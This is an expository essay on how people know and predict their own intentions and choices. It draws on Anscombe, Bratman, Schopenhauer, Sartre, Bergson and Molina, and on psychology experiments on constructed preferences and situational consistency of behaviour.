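# Knowing One's Own Intentions in Advance, and Predicting Choices from Stated Plans

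## What is the difference between intending, planning and predicting?

Knowledge of one's own future actions is a topic in logic, psychology and the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something on purpose. It concerns the relation between what people say they will do, what they are settled on doing when they say it, and what they later do. Most of the difficulties arise in an ordinary remark, such as a woman telling a friend on Sunday, "I'll go running at seven tomorrow."

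The remark raises three questions: whether she intends on Sunday to run, whether she will still intend to at seven on Monday, and whether she will run. To intend to do something is to be settled on doing it. This is more than wanting to, since she may want to run, also want to sleep late, and have decided nothing. It also differs from expecting to, since she may expect to oversleep without aiming to. An intention can exist before any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a survey of the field, describes someone who intends to write a book review and has yet to open the book. The runner is in much the same position on Sunday.

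A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. She can intend to run on Sunday and change her mind overnight. She can also drop the plan without reconsidering it, and *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) proposes a separate norm for cases of this kind. Or she can still intend to run at seven but find that she has locked herself in and can't get out.

The prediction can also come before the intention. Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, describes a speaker who thinks a trip to the store is a bad idea, but who will probably have some drinks later and knows that buying a party-size bag of snacks will then seem like a good idea. He can say "I will probably go to the store today" because he expects to form an intention that he now thinks unwise.

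Her own belief about what she will do on Monday is a separate matter. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* describes a person who intends to stop by the bookstore on the way home but does not believe she will, and a person who believes she will skip the bookstore without intending to skip it. Many philosophers deny that the first case is as described, because they hold that intending to do something includes believing one will do it.

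### Expressing an intention and making a prediction

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began *Intention* (1957) by distinguishing between expressing an intention and estimating what will happen. She used "prediction" broadly, to cover both of these and orders as well. Writers on her work now mostly use the word only for an estimate of what will happen, based on evidence.

A sentence's grammar does not determine whether it expresses an intention or a prediction. "I am going for a walk" usually expresses an intention and "I am going to be sick" usually expresses a prediction, but the right circumstances reverse them. Someone who has swallowed something harmful can say "I will be sick" and mean that she is about to make herself vomit. Lennertz gives an example of the opposite case, in which a woman reliably sleepwalks to the store whenever she naps. When her roommate asks where she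 will wander this afternoon, she predicts, "I will go to the store today," without expressing an intention.

Anscombe looked instead to the justification a speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains this with her example "I am going to fail this exam." A student asked why may answer that he has failed every other exam in the class, which is evidence for a prediction. Or he may answer that he really wants to annoy his parents, which explains why failing attracts him but would be strange to offer as evidence that he will fail. The runner's remark can also be justified in either way. "Because I sleep better when I run" justifies an intention, and "because I've gone every Monday since March" justifies a prediction.

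Speaks points out a complication in the test. A person who means to fail might also say "because I always do what I want." This is evidence, but it supports the conclusion that he will fail only if he already intends to fail. So an agent can cite evidence for what she will do even when that evidence depends on her intention. Near the end of the book, Anscombe avoids this problem by summarizing her view in terms of the question rather than the particular answer. She holds that a statement about one's own future expresses an intention when it makes sense to ask "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting.

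The two uses also fail in different ways. "I'll go running at seven" is a lie if, when she says it on Sunday, she has no intention of running. It stays a lie even if she wakes early, feels restless and runs after all. The remark can also be false because she does not run, even though she was truthful when she made it. Holton's *Anscombe II* quotes a passage in which Anscombe allows that an intention can be complete and still not be carried out, because something prevents the agent or because he changes his mind.

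When a weather forecaster says "dry" and it rains, the forecast was mistaken. When the runner says "I'll run" and stays in bed, Anscombe thought that in some such cases the mistake is "one of performance, not of judgment," meaning that the fault lies in what the runner did rather than in what she said. Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, whereas the shopper has bought the wrong thing. But if the runner fails to run because the gym she planned to use is shut on Mondays, she has made an ordinary error of judgement about the world.

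"I'll run" is a claim about Monday as well as about Sunday, whichever way she uses it. Asarnow, in *Noncognitivism in Metaethics and the Philosophy of Action*, gives two good reasons to reject the simpler view that the remark just reports a present intention and is true whenever the speaker has it. On that view, the remark would be true even if she never left her bed. And if two people look at one cookie and each says "I will eat that cookie," they plainly cannot both be right, although both may well have the intention. Philosophers still disagree over whether the two uses differ in meaning or only in what a listener can infer from them.

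Adding "probably" brings out how much a listener has to work out. Suppose the runner says "I'll probably go running at seven." Lennertz's cases suggest several things that she might be conveying:

- a bare forecast, as with a sleepwalker whose habits are a little less regular;
- a forecast that she will decide to run when the time comes;
- a conditional intention, to run if the rain holds off;
- an intention she has already formed, together with some doubt about whether she will carry it out.

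Lennertz argues that a busy person who hears that the eggs have run out and replies "I will probably go to the store today" is usually expressing something like an intention, and is already answerable for it. If she lends her car to a friend for the whole day, knowing that she can't get to the store without it, she makes a mistake as soon as she lends it. The snack buyer could lend his car without making that mistake, because he has not yet decided anything.

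### Plans

Michael Bratman (1987) developed the most prominent theory of plans. He describes a plan as an intention for later, usually incomplete, around which a person organises other decisions. On Sunday the runner has decided what time to run, and perhaps nothing else. She can choose the route once she sees the weather.

Before she made her plan, she was deliberating, that is, weighing reasons in order to settle what to do. The plan settles whether to run and raises other questions, such as when to set the alarm and where she left her shoes. According to Bratman's later essay *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), plans pose problems about means and also filter the options that a person will consider as solutions. For example, she no longer considers a seven o'clock phone call on Monday. A mere desire to run would not do this. A desire influences conduct but can be outweighed, whereas if at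 seven she still intends to run and nothing is in the way, she will at least try.

Plans also resist reconsideration. Once she has decided, she does not normally reopen the question every few hours. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, attributes this to our limited time and attention and our strong need to coordinate. People mostly rely on habits about when to reconsider, without deliberating about whether to do so. She would still have good reason to reconsider if she had a fever on Monday morning.

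Rational intentions must also be consistent with each other and with one's beliefs. The runner can want to run at seven and want to be asleep at seven without being irrational, but she cannot rationally intend both. She also cannot rationally plan to run in the park at seven while believing that she will be on a train then. If she believes that she will not wake without an alarm, rationality requires her to set one or give up the plan.

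Bratman argues that planning in this way is useful. Plans allow people to decide in advance for moments when they will think badly or have no chance to think, such as half past six on a dark morning. They make long projects possible, such as training for a marathon, in which Monday's run is of little use unless Wednesday's follows. They also help other people coordinate with the planner, so that a friend can arrange to be at the park gate. Bratman has since added that consistent plans are part of governing oneself, which is worth having for its own sake. Critics including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny call the supposed requirements on plans a myth and hold that the only relevant reasons are those for and against the actions themselves. If they are right, a person whose plans clash has broken no special rule of planning, but Bratman's description of what plans do would remain largely intact.

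### When a plan and a disposition diverge

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and it shows in behaviour. Suppose that on cold, dark mornings the runner usually turns off the alarm and goes back to sleep, as she has on eight of the last ten. She has that disposition whatever she planned the night before.

Her behavior on Sunday evening suggests that she did intend to run, since an intention has effects long before the time to act. She sets the alarm, puts her shoes by the door, refuses a late drink and tells a colleague that she cannot talk at seven. If she had merely said the words, she would have no reason to do these things, except for show. The eight mornings are evidence of what she does when the alarm rings, not of whether she intended to run. Intending does involve some dispositions, and Bratman includes a tendency to keep the intention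 without reconsidering it. She can have that tendency on Sunday evening and also have another that overrides it at half past six.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Bratman's case of a man who intends to mail some bills on the way to work but does not believe he will, because he knows he is forgetful. Philosophers who think that intending to do something includes believing you will do it reply that he intends only to try. This reply does not obviously help, because he knows that if he forgets the bills, he will not try to mail them either. Whether he intends to mail them or only to try, he is settled on doing something that he has reason to doubt he will do.

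A disposition can also exist without a plan. Someone who reaches for her phone every morning on waking has probably never decided to, yet an observer could predict it more confidently than most of the things she plans. Anyone who wants to know whether the runner will run can therefore consider both what she has said and what she has done on such mornings before. How much weight her word deserves depends on how often people follow through on their plans, which psychologists have measured.

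### Promises, trust and planning around oneself

Suppose she stays in bed while her friend waits at the gate. If her remark was only a forecast, she was wrong, but the friend has little to complain about. If she was expressing an intention, she was free to change her mind, though she might owe the friend a message. If she promised, changing her mind does not release her, and she can't claim afterwards that she was only making a forecast by pointing out how rarely she gets up.

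People react differently to failures of planning and failures of prediction. In Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, Bratman observes that people who forget a long-scheduled meeting or double-book themselves call it a mistake, blame themselves and apologise. He takes this as a sign that people hold themselves to norms of planning. People seldom react this way when they wrongly predict the traffic.

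Trusting the runner's word is different from trusting her record, and the friend can reach different conclusions from each. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." Between friends, it can still be the most useful thing to say. If the runner says "I'm planning to run at seven, but don't wait for me," the friend knows both what the runner intends and that she might not do it, and can decide whether to set out.

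The runner has to make the same distinction when she plans around her own behaviour. She treats Monday's run as fixed when she schedules breakfast for eight, but she treats her behaviour on dark mornings as a fact about the world, like the weather, when she puts her alarm across the room. She can do this without giving up the intention, since the alarm is a means of carrying it out.

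## Is the will fixed beforehand or formed afresh in each situation?

When the runner says on Sunday that she will run the next morning, something in her may already settle what she will do when the alarm rings. If so, she or her friend could in principle discover it before Monday. If she will decide only at half past six, the only evidence available on Sunday is her plan and her past mornings. Philosophers have defended extreme forms of both views, and psychologists have since collected evidence on milder versions.

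### Schopenhauer on character

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer wrote his *Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1841) for a competition held by the Royal Society of Sciences in Norway, which had asked whether self-consciousness can prove that the human will is free. He answered that it cannot, and won the prize. By looking inward, a person learns that she can do what she wills, so that if she wills to turn left, she turns left, but she doesn't learn whether she could have willed to turn right.

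Janaway (2012), in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, quotes the most famous illustration from Schopenhauer's essay. A man finishes work at six o'clock and tells himself that he could go to the club, climb the tower to see the sunset, or run out of the gate and never come back. He thinks he is going home to his wife just as freely. Schopenhauer compares him to water in a still pond that thinks it could rise in waves or boil away, and is staying calm by choice. Water does rise in waves in a storm and boil away over a fire. Likewise, the man would run out of the gate if he had the right motives, but this evening he lacks them.

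For Schopenhauer, a motive is a perception or thought that causes an action. Its effect depends on the person's character, which he also called her will, much as the sun's heat affects wax and fruit differently. People can deliberate because they can think about things that are not in front of them, but he described deliberation as a contest that the strongest motive wins. He compared someone making up her mind to a spectator watching a wobbling pole to see which way it falls. People don't experience their own decisions this way, but Janaway suggests that Schopenhauer meant the image to correct the ordinary feeling of being in control.

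Schopenhauer held that character is individual, inborn and unchanging, and that people learn their own character only from experience. On this view, the runner has to learn her character from what she does, just as she would learn a friend's, and whatever she learns stays true because her character never changes.

Schopenhauer's evidence that character never changes is thin. He points to children who turn out very differently despite having the same upbringing, and argues that if any person could equally well do either of two opposite things in any situation, nothing about the person would explain such differences. This supports the view that people bring something of their own to a situation, but what they bring could still change at forty. As Janaway notes, the sayings, poets and ancient authorities Schopenhauer cites show only that many people have believed character is constant.

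Janaway adds that the case against free will does not need this premise. If a man is mean and resentful for years and then becomes generous, each of his acts could still follow necessarily from the character he had at the time. Self-knowledge, however, requires the premise. If the runner's character may have changed since March, her record since then may not reflect the character she has now.

In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), Schopenhauer explained apparent changes of character as changes in what a person knows or believes. An egoist who becomes convinced that heaven will repay every gift a hundredfold may start giving to the poor while remaining an egoist. This makes the doctrine that character is fixed hard to refute, since a new belief or an unnoticed side of the character can account for almost any change in conduct. It also makes the doctrine less useful for prediction,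 because to know what the egoist will do with his money next year, one has to know what he will believe then.

### Why a resolution is not yet willing

Schopenhauer thought that we learn almost nothing about a person from her wishes. A wish is a response to the impression of the moment, and shows what human beings in general can want. A resolution is better evidence about the person, because she makes it after weighing reasons, and different people resolve differently. But he held that even the person who made a resolution can be certain of it only when she acts.

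Schopenhauer thought that a decision about the future is reasoning about what one will later will, and that it can change until one carries it out. Janaway explains that, for Schopenhauer, to will an action is to do it; there is no purely mental act of will that then causes the body to move. On this view, a runner who intends to run on Sunday evening has not yet willed to run. Her intention is more like a forecast of her will, and it may be mistaken.

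This gives too little weight to her intention. Setting the alarm and refusing a late drink are deeds too, so by Schopenhauer's own standard they are evidence of what she wills. They show that on Sunday evening the thought of running moves her more than the thought of a drink, but not whether it will move her more than a warm bed.

A person who watches herself for long enough gains what Schopenhauer called acquired character, which is accurate knowledge of her own lasting qualities. In a passage Murphy quotes in *Acquired character*, someone who has it "knows for certain what he may entrust to himself". Murphy's examples of people without it include a friend who drifts from finance to French to teaching to plans for a mushroom farm, and an acquaintance who regrets every restaurant order before the waiter has left the table. The friend may simply need more years. Murphy also argues that a person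 can have acquired character in one part of life and lack it in others, so the runner might know exactly what to expect of herself at work and still be wrong about what she will do in the mornings.

Schopenhauer offered an explanation of why this knowledge comes so slowly. Reason works with general concepts, so it shows a person everything that human beings can do. The runner reads about people who train before dawn and correctly concludes that a human being can do this. She has to stay in bed on several mornings before she learns that, so far, she does not do it herself.

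If Schopenhauer is right, she has little advantage over a friend who has kept count. She knows more about her current thoughts, but neither of them can see her character directly. She would still have reason to deliberate if her will were fixed. Schopenhauer considered the objection that if character settles everything, we may as well give in to every inclination. He replied that character produces its results through causes, which include inner struggle. If she is the sort of person who gets up only after a long argument with herself, she still has to have that argument to get up.

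### Sartre's gambler

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre defended nearly the opposite view in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He described a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to play again and then finds himself near the tables. Hatzimoysis, in *Anguish and Anxiety*, stresses that the gambler remembers his decision, as a fact about his past, and is not worried about how the night will go. He would like the decision to hold him back as a locked door would, but he realises that it will not unless he makes it again now.

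Sartre called this experience anguish, and distinguished it from fear. Someone on a high balcony may fear that she will fall, but she feels anguish at the thought that she might throw herself over. The threat in the second case is her own future conduct. Hatzimoysis compares anguish to having an appointment with oneself at the end of the day and worrying about missing it, because one is no longer sure one wants to go.

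Sartre thought that a gambler's resolution last week could not decide what he does tonight, because a fact is a reason to act only in light of an aim the person already has. Morriston (1977), in *Freedom, Determinism, and Chance in the Early Philosophy of Sartre*, explains this with a soldier who sees an enemy behind a tree. The sight is a reason to fire only because the soldier is already trying to win the battle. In the same way, the gambler's debts are a reason to stay away from the tables only while he is still trying to get his family out of trouble. He has to adopt that aim himself, because no fact about the past, including one about his own mind, can give it to him.

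Morriston does not think this refutes determinism. Sartre argued that existing facts cannot determine an act because an act aims at something that does not exist yet. But the aim itself exists now and could have a cause, as when a person acts on a suggestion a hypnotist gave her earlier. Schopenhauer could accept everything in the gambler's story and add that the man is about to discover what he wills. The example does show that remembering a sincere resolution does not by itself guarantee the act, though the resolution may still make the act much more likely.

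Sartre thought that each person has a fundamental project, a very general choice of how to be in the world, which gives her particular choices their meaning. One of Morriston's examples is "I will make myself be the thief that others have made of me." The project makes some acts likely and others very unlikely, but it doesn't require any one of them, much as a few notes of a tune can change while the tune remains recognisable.

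A hiker in *Being and Nothingness* illustrates how much a person's project limits his choices. He is tired, throws down his pack and refuses to go on, while companions who are equally tired keep walking. Sartre agreed that the hiker could have continued, but only by changing his whole way of relating to his body and to difficulty. A friend who knew him well could have made a good prediction that he would stop, but not a certain one, because a complete change of project is always possible.

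Sartre and Schopenhauer both deny that the real choice takes place in deliberation. For Schopenhauer, the outcome of competing motives depends on a character that the person did not choose. For Sartre, a person's project has already given her reasons their weight by the time she considers them, and her conscious decision only expresses the result. They disagree about whether this underlying character or project can change, and whether the person chose it.

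On Sartre's view, the runner is always dimly aware of her project, but she may need a long course of what he called existential psychoanalysis to put it into words. Even then, the words would describe a choice she is still making. Her friend can use how she has lived to form reasonable expectations about Monday, but neither of them can be certain what she will do.

Morriston thinks Sartre's theory fails on its own terms. Sartre held that it makes no sense to ask why a person has one fundamental project and not another, since all the person's reasons depend on that project. Morriston objects that an ultimate choice made for no reason looks like chance. And if the project explains all our choices without being a choice itself, it is hard to distinguish from what Schopenhauer called character.

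### Bergson's Peter and Paul

Henri Bergson, another French philosopher, thought that both sides in such disputes made the same mistake about time. In *Time and Free Will* (1889) he imagined that Peter has to make a serious decision and that Paul, a philosopher, knows all the conditions under which Peter will act. He asked whether Paul could predict the decision with certainty.

To predict what Peter will do, Paul has to know how strong Peter's feelings are. A description such as "very jealous" is not enough, because the full importance of the jealousy will appear only in what Peter does, which Paul cannot yet use. Paul could instead feel the jealousy exactly as Peter feels it. But each feeling takes its quality from everything that came before, so Paul would need to have all the same experiences, in the same order and with the same body. Bergson concluded that Paul and Peter would then be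 one person, who has lived Peter's life up to the act and can only perform it.

Bergson contrasted this with astronomy. An astronomer can take an afternoon to calculate an eclipse centuries away, because the calculation works however long the interval takes to pass. But ten years of jealousy compressed into an afternoon would be a different feeling.

The argument assumes that every detail of a life might matter to the decision, which is implausible for many decisions. The runner's friend can make a fairly good forecast from ten mornings without reliving any of them. Bergson accepted that people make such forecasts, but he regarded them as judgements about someone's character so far, and so about the past. He was arguing against the claim that choices can be predicted with certainty. Schopenhauer could have accepted that such certainty is unattainable in practice, since he thought that only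 experience reveals character. But he would have insisted that Peter's act was the only one possible, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

### Choices in situations that never arise

The friend can check her forecast on Monday. Suppose instead that the runner breaks her ankle on Sunday night and the alarm never rings. We can still ask whether she would have run, but the question may not have an answer.

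Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit, argued in his *Concordia* (1588) that God knows what every free person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Theologians call this middle knowledge because Molina placed it between God's knowledge of what is necessary and God's knowledge of what he has decided to bring about. Molina meant it to explain how God could plan the course of history while leaving people free. God would know in advance how each person would choose, and could decide which situations to put them in.

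Defenders of the doctrine often cited a story from the first book of Samuel. David, in the town of Keilah, asks God whether King Saul will come for him and whether the townsmen will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The answers seem to have been true, but only about what would have happened if David had stayed.

The American philosopher Robert Adams, in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977), asked what could make a claim like "Saul would have besieged Keilah" true. If the runner runs on Monday, her run makes Sunday's prediction true, but Saul's siege never happened. Nor could the claim be true because Saul had to besiege the town, since Molina was speaking of free choices. Adams thought that Saul's character and intentions support only the claim that he would probably have besieged the town, because a free agent can act out of character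 or change his mind.

The main reply is that Adams demands too much. Alvin Plantinga, another American philosopher, found it clearer that some statements of this kind are true than that something must ground every truth in the way Adams required. Many people feel the same about ordinary cases. If a man has turned down every cigarette for thirty years, it seems fussy to say only that he would "probably" have turned one down if someone had offered it yesterday. But this example convinces because his disposition is so strong, and Adams allowed that kind of support. The runner stayed in bed on eight mornings out of ten, so "she would probably have slept in" seems to be as much as anyone is entitled to say about her.

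Schopenhauer can easily answer Adams, because he thought that character and circumstances together leave only one possible act. But the choice is then no longer free in Molina's sense. For Sartre, a statement about what she would have done can describe her project up to Sunday, but nothing makes it more definite than that.

### What psychologists have found

The American psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed evidence that people often form a preference when asked for one, rather than recalling one they already had. Some of the best evidence came from experiments he had run with Sarah Lichtenstein, in which people saw pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small win, and the other a small chance of a large win. In the first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair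 in which they had chosen the safer bet. A single fixed ranking would not produce opposite answers to the two questions. Slovic proposed that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that much for each of several products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might really have to buy it. For a cordless keyboard, students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. Although an irrelevant number affected their offers, the students still ranked the products sensibly, with more than 95 per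 cent valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

In another of their experiments, people heard an unpleasant noise and said how much money they would want for hearing it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40.

The size of these effects is in doubt. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) used the same kind of manipulation and found very weak effects on the prices people put on ordinary goods, and none on the prices they put on lotteries. Few students had ever priced the kinds of products used in the original study, whereas someone who has bought the same coffee every day for years knows what she will pay for it. So the evidence that people form preferences on the spot is strongest where they have little experience, and weaker for settled habits or deep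 loyalties.

Psychologists used to look for evidence of stability in broad traits, such as honesty or aggressiveness, that would show up in every situation, but the results were disappointing. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that a person's behavior in one kind of situation usually predicts her behavior in another only weakly. This is a problem for the simplest picture of a fixed character, in which a generous person is generous both at home and at work.

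Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) then looked for stability of a different kind. At a residential summer camp for children with social and behavioural difficulties, staff recorded an average of 167 hours of behaviour for each of 84 children over six weeks. The researchers compared five situations: another child teases the child or approaches in a friendly way, or an adult praises, warns or punishes the child. For each situation, they measured how far a child's behaviour differed from the group norm, to correct for effects common to most children, such as teasing making nearly everyone angrier than praise does.

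The researchers then split the occasions into two sets and checked whether each child had the same pattern of highs and lows in both. For verbal aggression, the average correlation between the two patterns was 0.47, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. For physical aggression, it was only about 0.2. Two children could therefore be equally aggressive overall but differ consistently in when they lashed out, one when adults gave warnings and the other when children tried to be friendly.

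These patterns show that a person can seem inconsistent if we average over situations, but fairly consistent if we look at one kind of situation at a time. The patterns were real but loose, and they come from one group of children over one summer, so they cannot show that character is inborn or lifelong.

### A fixed rule and a fresh choice

The camp study suggests a position between Schopenhauer and Sartre. A person might have a stable rule that maps situations to acts and still work out each choice when the situation arises. For example, the runner and her neighbour might behave as follows when the alarm rings.

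| Situation at half past six | The runner | Her neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and light | Runs | Runs |
| Cold and dark, after a bad night | Goes back to sleep | Goes back to sleep |
| Cold and dark, after a good night | Runs | Goes back to sleep |
| Cold and dark, after a bad night, with a friend at the door | Sends the friend away | Runs |

If good nights are about as common as friends at the door, the two women run equally often. Someone who only counted runs would think them equally reliable, but a friend who wants company should ask the neighbour rather than the runner.

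Neither woman has to know about this table. After a good night's sleep, the runner may lie in bed thinking about the cold and about how well she feels after a run, and then get up. The next time she sleeps well, she may think it through again and make the same choice. Similarly, most people haven't memorized the answer to 17 times 24, but they get 408 every time they work it out carefully. So a choice may have been predictable even if the person made it on the spot.

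The pricing experiments partly fit this picture. The students seem to have made up their prices as they went along, but the experimenters could predict, though only for groups, that higher numbers would lead to higher offers. Each student saw one number, so the study does not show whether any individual would respond to numbers the same way twice. It also suggests that a complete table would need to include details nobody would think to record.

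The middle position can become true by definition. If the runner stays in bed after a good night, someone can always add a row to the table saying that this morning was colder. Schopenhauer defended constant character in much the same way. The middle position has content only if we write down the rows first and then check them against the next ten mornings. The camp study suggests that the entries will be tendencies, firmer for some kinds of behaviour than for others. They may also change over the years, but a forecast only requires the table to be accurate on the day in question.

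To predict an act from such a table, one has to know both the rule and the situation. The runner may know the rule perfectly but not how well she will sleep. Her friend may know that the neighbour's baby will be crying all night, and so make a better forecast than she can. Schopenhauer's advice to learn from one's deeds still applies, but the runner should note what kind of morning it was as well as whether she ran, because a single deed is evidence about only one row of the table.

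She could also try to find out what she would do by imagining the cold bedroom, but she would be deciding on Sunday evening, when she is warm and wide awake. Being asked on Sunday whether she will run is also a situation, and she responds to it by saying yes. She may sincerely say yes every Sunday and still go back to sleep every time she is supposed to run.

Sartre would probably accept the table as a description of how she has lived but object to calling it a rule she has. In his view, a bad night counts as a reason to go back to sleep because of the kind of life she is choosing. It doesn't cause her to go back to sleep, and she could choose a different life. He would be especially suspicious if she showed the table to her friend and said that she simply isn't someone who gets up after a bad night. She would be treating her own conduct as a fact that has nothing to do with her, which he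 called bad faith.

He could also point out that she is in the same position with the table as the gambler is with his resolution. On Monday, after a bad night, she can remember the second row, but she still has to decide whether to get up. A defender of the middle position can agree, and add that people who remember such things in bed usually go back to sleep anyway. If she gets up, Sartre can call it a new choice of herself, and Schopenhauer can call it a side of her character that she had not seen before. One such morning would not show which of them is right, but it would give her friend reason to see what she does after the next few bad nights before relying on the old table.

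## How does a person know what they intend?

A friend who counts the runner's bad nights is collecting evidence about her, but the runner can say what she intends without collecting any. If someone asks her on Sunday evening what she is doing tomorrow, she answers at once, and it would be odd if she first checked whether her shoes were by the door. So she seems to have a way of knowing her intention that her friend lacks. Philosophers disagree about what this way of knowing is, and about whether it also lets her know what she will do on Monday.

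### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it or inferring it from evidence. People can usually tell how their legs are positioned in the same way. Anscombe made the same claim about actions that reach beyond the body, such as opening a window or painting a wall yellow. The painter may look at the wall to see whether she has missed a corner, but not to find out that she is painting it.

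Anscombe's claim covers an action only under some descriptions. A woman may know that she is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to her neighbour. If someone asks why she is sawing her neighbour's plank, she can answer "I didn't know I was," and in that case she was not sawing her neighbour's plank intentionally. For Anscombe, knowing what one is doing is part of what makes an action intentional.

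Opening a window is moving one's arms so that the window opens, and anyone in the room can see whether it has opened. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, explains why it is puzzling that the agent could know the same fact without looking. Anscombe thought that what a person does and what happens are the same thing, so she rejected the view that the agent knows only her intention this way and learns the rest by looking, as everyone else does.

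Anscombe illustrated her view by describing how she wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. When she said what she was writing, she saw no need to add "if my intention is getting executed." She also imagined a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, only by giving orders. He gets no reports, but he uses his superhuman imagination to keep track of each stage, so that every order fits what the workers have already done. If they obey him, he can say what the house is like. A visitor would know this by looking at the house, but the director knows it because he decided what the house would be like. Anscombe called his knowledge practical knowledge.

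A claim to such knowledge can fail because the person makes a mistake in acting. In Anscombe's example, a shopper puts margarine in his basket instead of the butter on his list, while a detective follows him and lists what he takes. Philosophers now say that the two lists differ in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes: the detective's list is supposed to match the basket, and the basket is supposed to match the shopper's list. Someone who says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, another of Anscombe's examples, also makes the mistake in acting.

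Readers disagree about whether any knowledge is left after a mistake of this kind. In the blackboard passage, Anscombe considers that the chalk might not have worked, then writes that her knowledge would have been the same anyway. Some readers take this to be her own view, which would make practical knowledge independent of what happens. Özaltun argues that Anscombe is voicing an objection and then mocks the idea of knowing something that is not the case. In Özaltun's example, a person says "I will visit a friend," but gets lost and never arrives. Her mistake was not printing a map. She was sincere and right about what she meant to do, but she did not know that she would visit her friend, because she didn't visit her.

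Whether or not Anscombe meant it, this reading is easier to defend as philosophy, because nobody can know something false. So if the runner is still in bed at eight on Monday, she did not know on Sunday that she would run, even if her only mistake was failing to get up.

Anscombe applied her account to future actions as well. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) defends this with the example of a teacher who has planned what to write on the board and knows what she is going to write before she starts. Sensations from her arm cannot be the source of this knowledge, because she has not moved yet. If something stops her, we would say that she did not know she would write it after all, though she was right about what she was going to write. Newstead accepts that such knowledge is fallible. The teacher is a favourable case, however, because she writes on boards every day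 and the lesson may be minutes away, whereas the runner has to get through a night first.

### Certainty from deciding

Hampshire and Hart (1958) argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* that a person can be certain of what she will do because she has decided to do it, without relying on evidence. While the runner is making up her mind, she does not know what she will do. She settles the question by considering reasons for acting, such as sleeping better when she runs. Once she has decided, she is certain, and she does not have to look for signs of what she will do.

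Suppose she instead says she is certain to stay in bed, because she has usually done so before. On Hampshire and Hart's view, she is then treating Monday's act as at least partly outside her control, like a sneeze. They hold that she cannot be certain what she will do while she thinks it is still up to her and has not made up her mind.

The argument is most convincing when applied to certainty. Someone who has ordered soup at the same café every Friday for a year can be fairly sure that she will order it again and still read the menu with an open mind, because her evidence leaves her something to decide. A further dispute is whether she can also assign a probability to choosing the soup while she is still deciding.

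The argument also leaves room for doubt about whether a person will do what she has decided to do. Deciding removes the uncertainty that came from not having decided, but she can still forget, oversleep or change her mind, which is why the runner sets an alarm even after deciding to run.

### Does intending include believing that one will act?

If deciding makes a person certain of what she will do, intending to do something seems to include believing that one will do it. This view, often called cognitivism about intention, has some support in ordinary speech. People express intentions by saying "I'm going to run," which looks like a statement of belief about the future, and Grice's "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. Cognitivism would also explain why intentions have to be consistent. If the runner intended to be in the park at seven and on a train at seven, she would have contradictory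 beliefs about Monday, which everyone already has reason to avoid.

Defenders disagree about how the belief and the intention are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several versions:

- Grice thought that a person infers what she will do from the state of her will, together with what she knows about her abilities. The state of the will that she starts from cannot itself include the belief.
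- David Velleman, in his early work, described an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true. The runner expects to run, and a general desire to understand her own conduct moves her to do what she expects.
- Kieran Setiya describes an intention as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate the action.

Bratman objected to Velleman that if people want to do what they expect to do, someone who expects to mispronounce a word should feel drawn to mispronounce it. Setiya's version avoids this consequence, because expecting to mispronounce a word does not normally guide anyone's speech. But it does not explain why some beliefs about the future can guide action and others cannot.

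The American philosopher Donald Davidson offered a counterexample to the idea that a person who does something intentionally must believe he is doing it. A man writes on the top sheet of a stack with carbon paper between the pages, trying to make ten copies at once. He presses hard, but he can't tell whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, yet he does not believe that he is. The example is also a problem for Anscombe, who held that a person acting intentionally must know what he is doing.

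One reply is that he intends only to try to make ten copies. But if the bottom sheets turn out blank, he has still tried, and it would be strange to say that he has done everything he intended.

Michael Thompson, who defends Anscombe, has a better reply. "He is crossing the road" can be true of a man whom a car hits before he reaches the other side. Likewise, "he is making ten copies" can be true even if the man never succeeds. If the tenth sheet is blank, he can go over the words again. So he may know that he is making ten copies without knowing that this attempt will work, or that he will ever finish. The reply is less convincing if he has only one form left and a courier is waiting, because he then can't try again.

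Setiya considers someone recovering from paralysis who tries, under anaesthetic, to clench her fist behind her back. She may be clenching it, and intend to, without believing that she is. He responds by treating belief as a matter of degree. Forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act, but she may still be far from sure.

Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but he knows that he tends to ride without thinking and may go straight past. He has no settled belief either way. The carbon copier doubts whether his hand can do the job, whereas the cyclist is sure he can stop but doubts whether he will think of it at the right corner.

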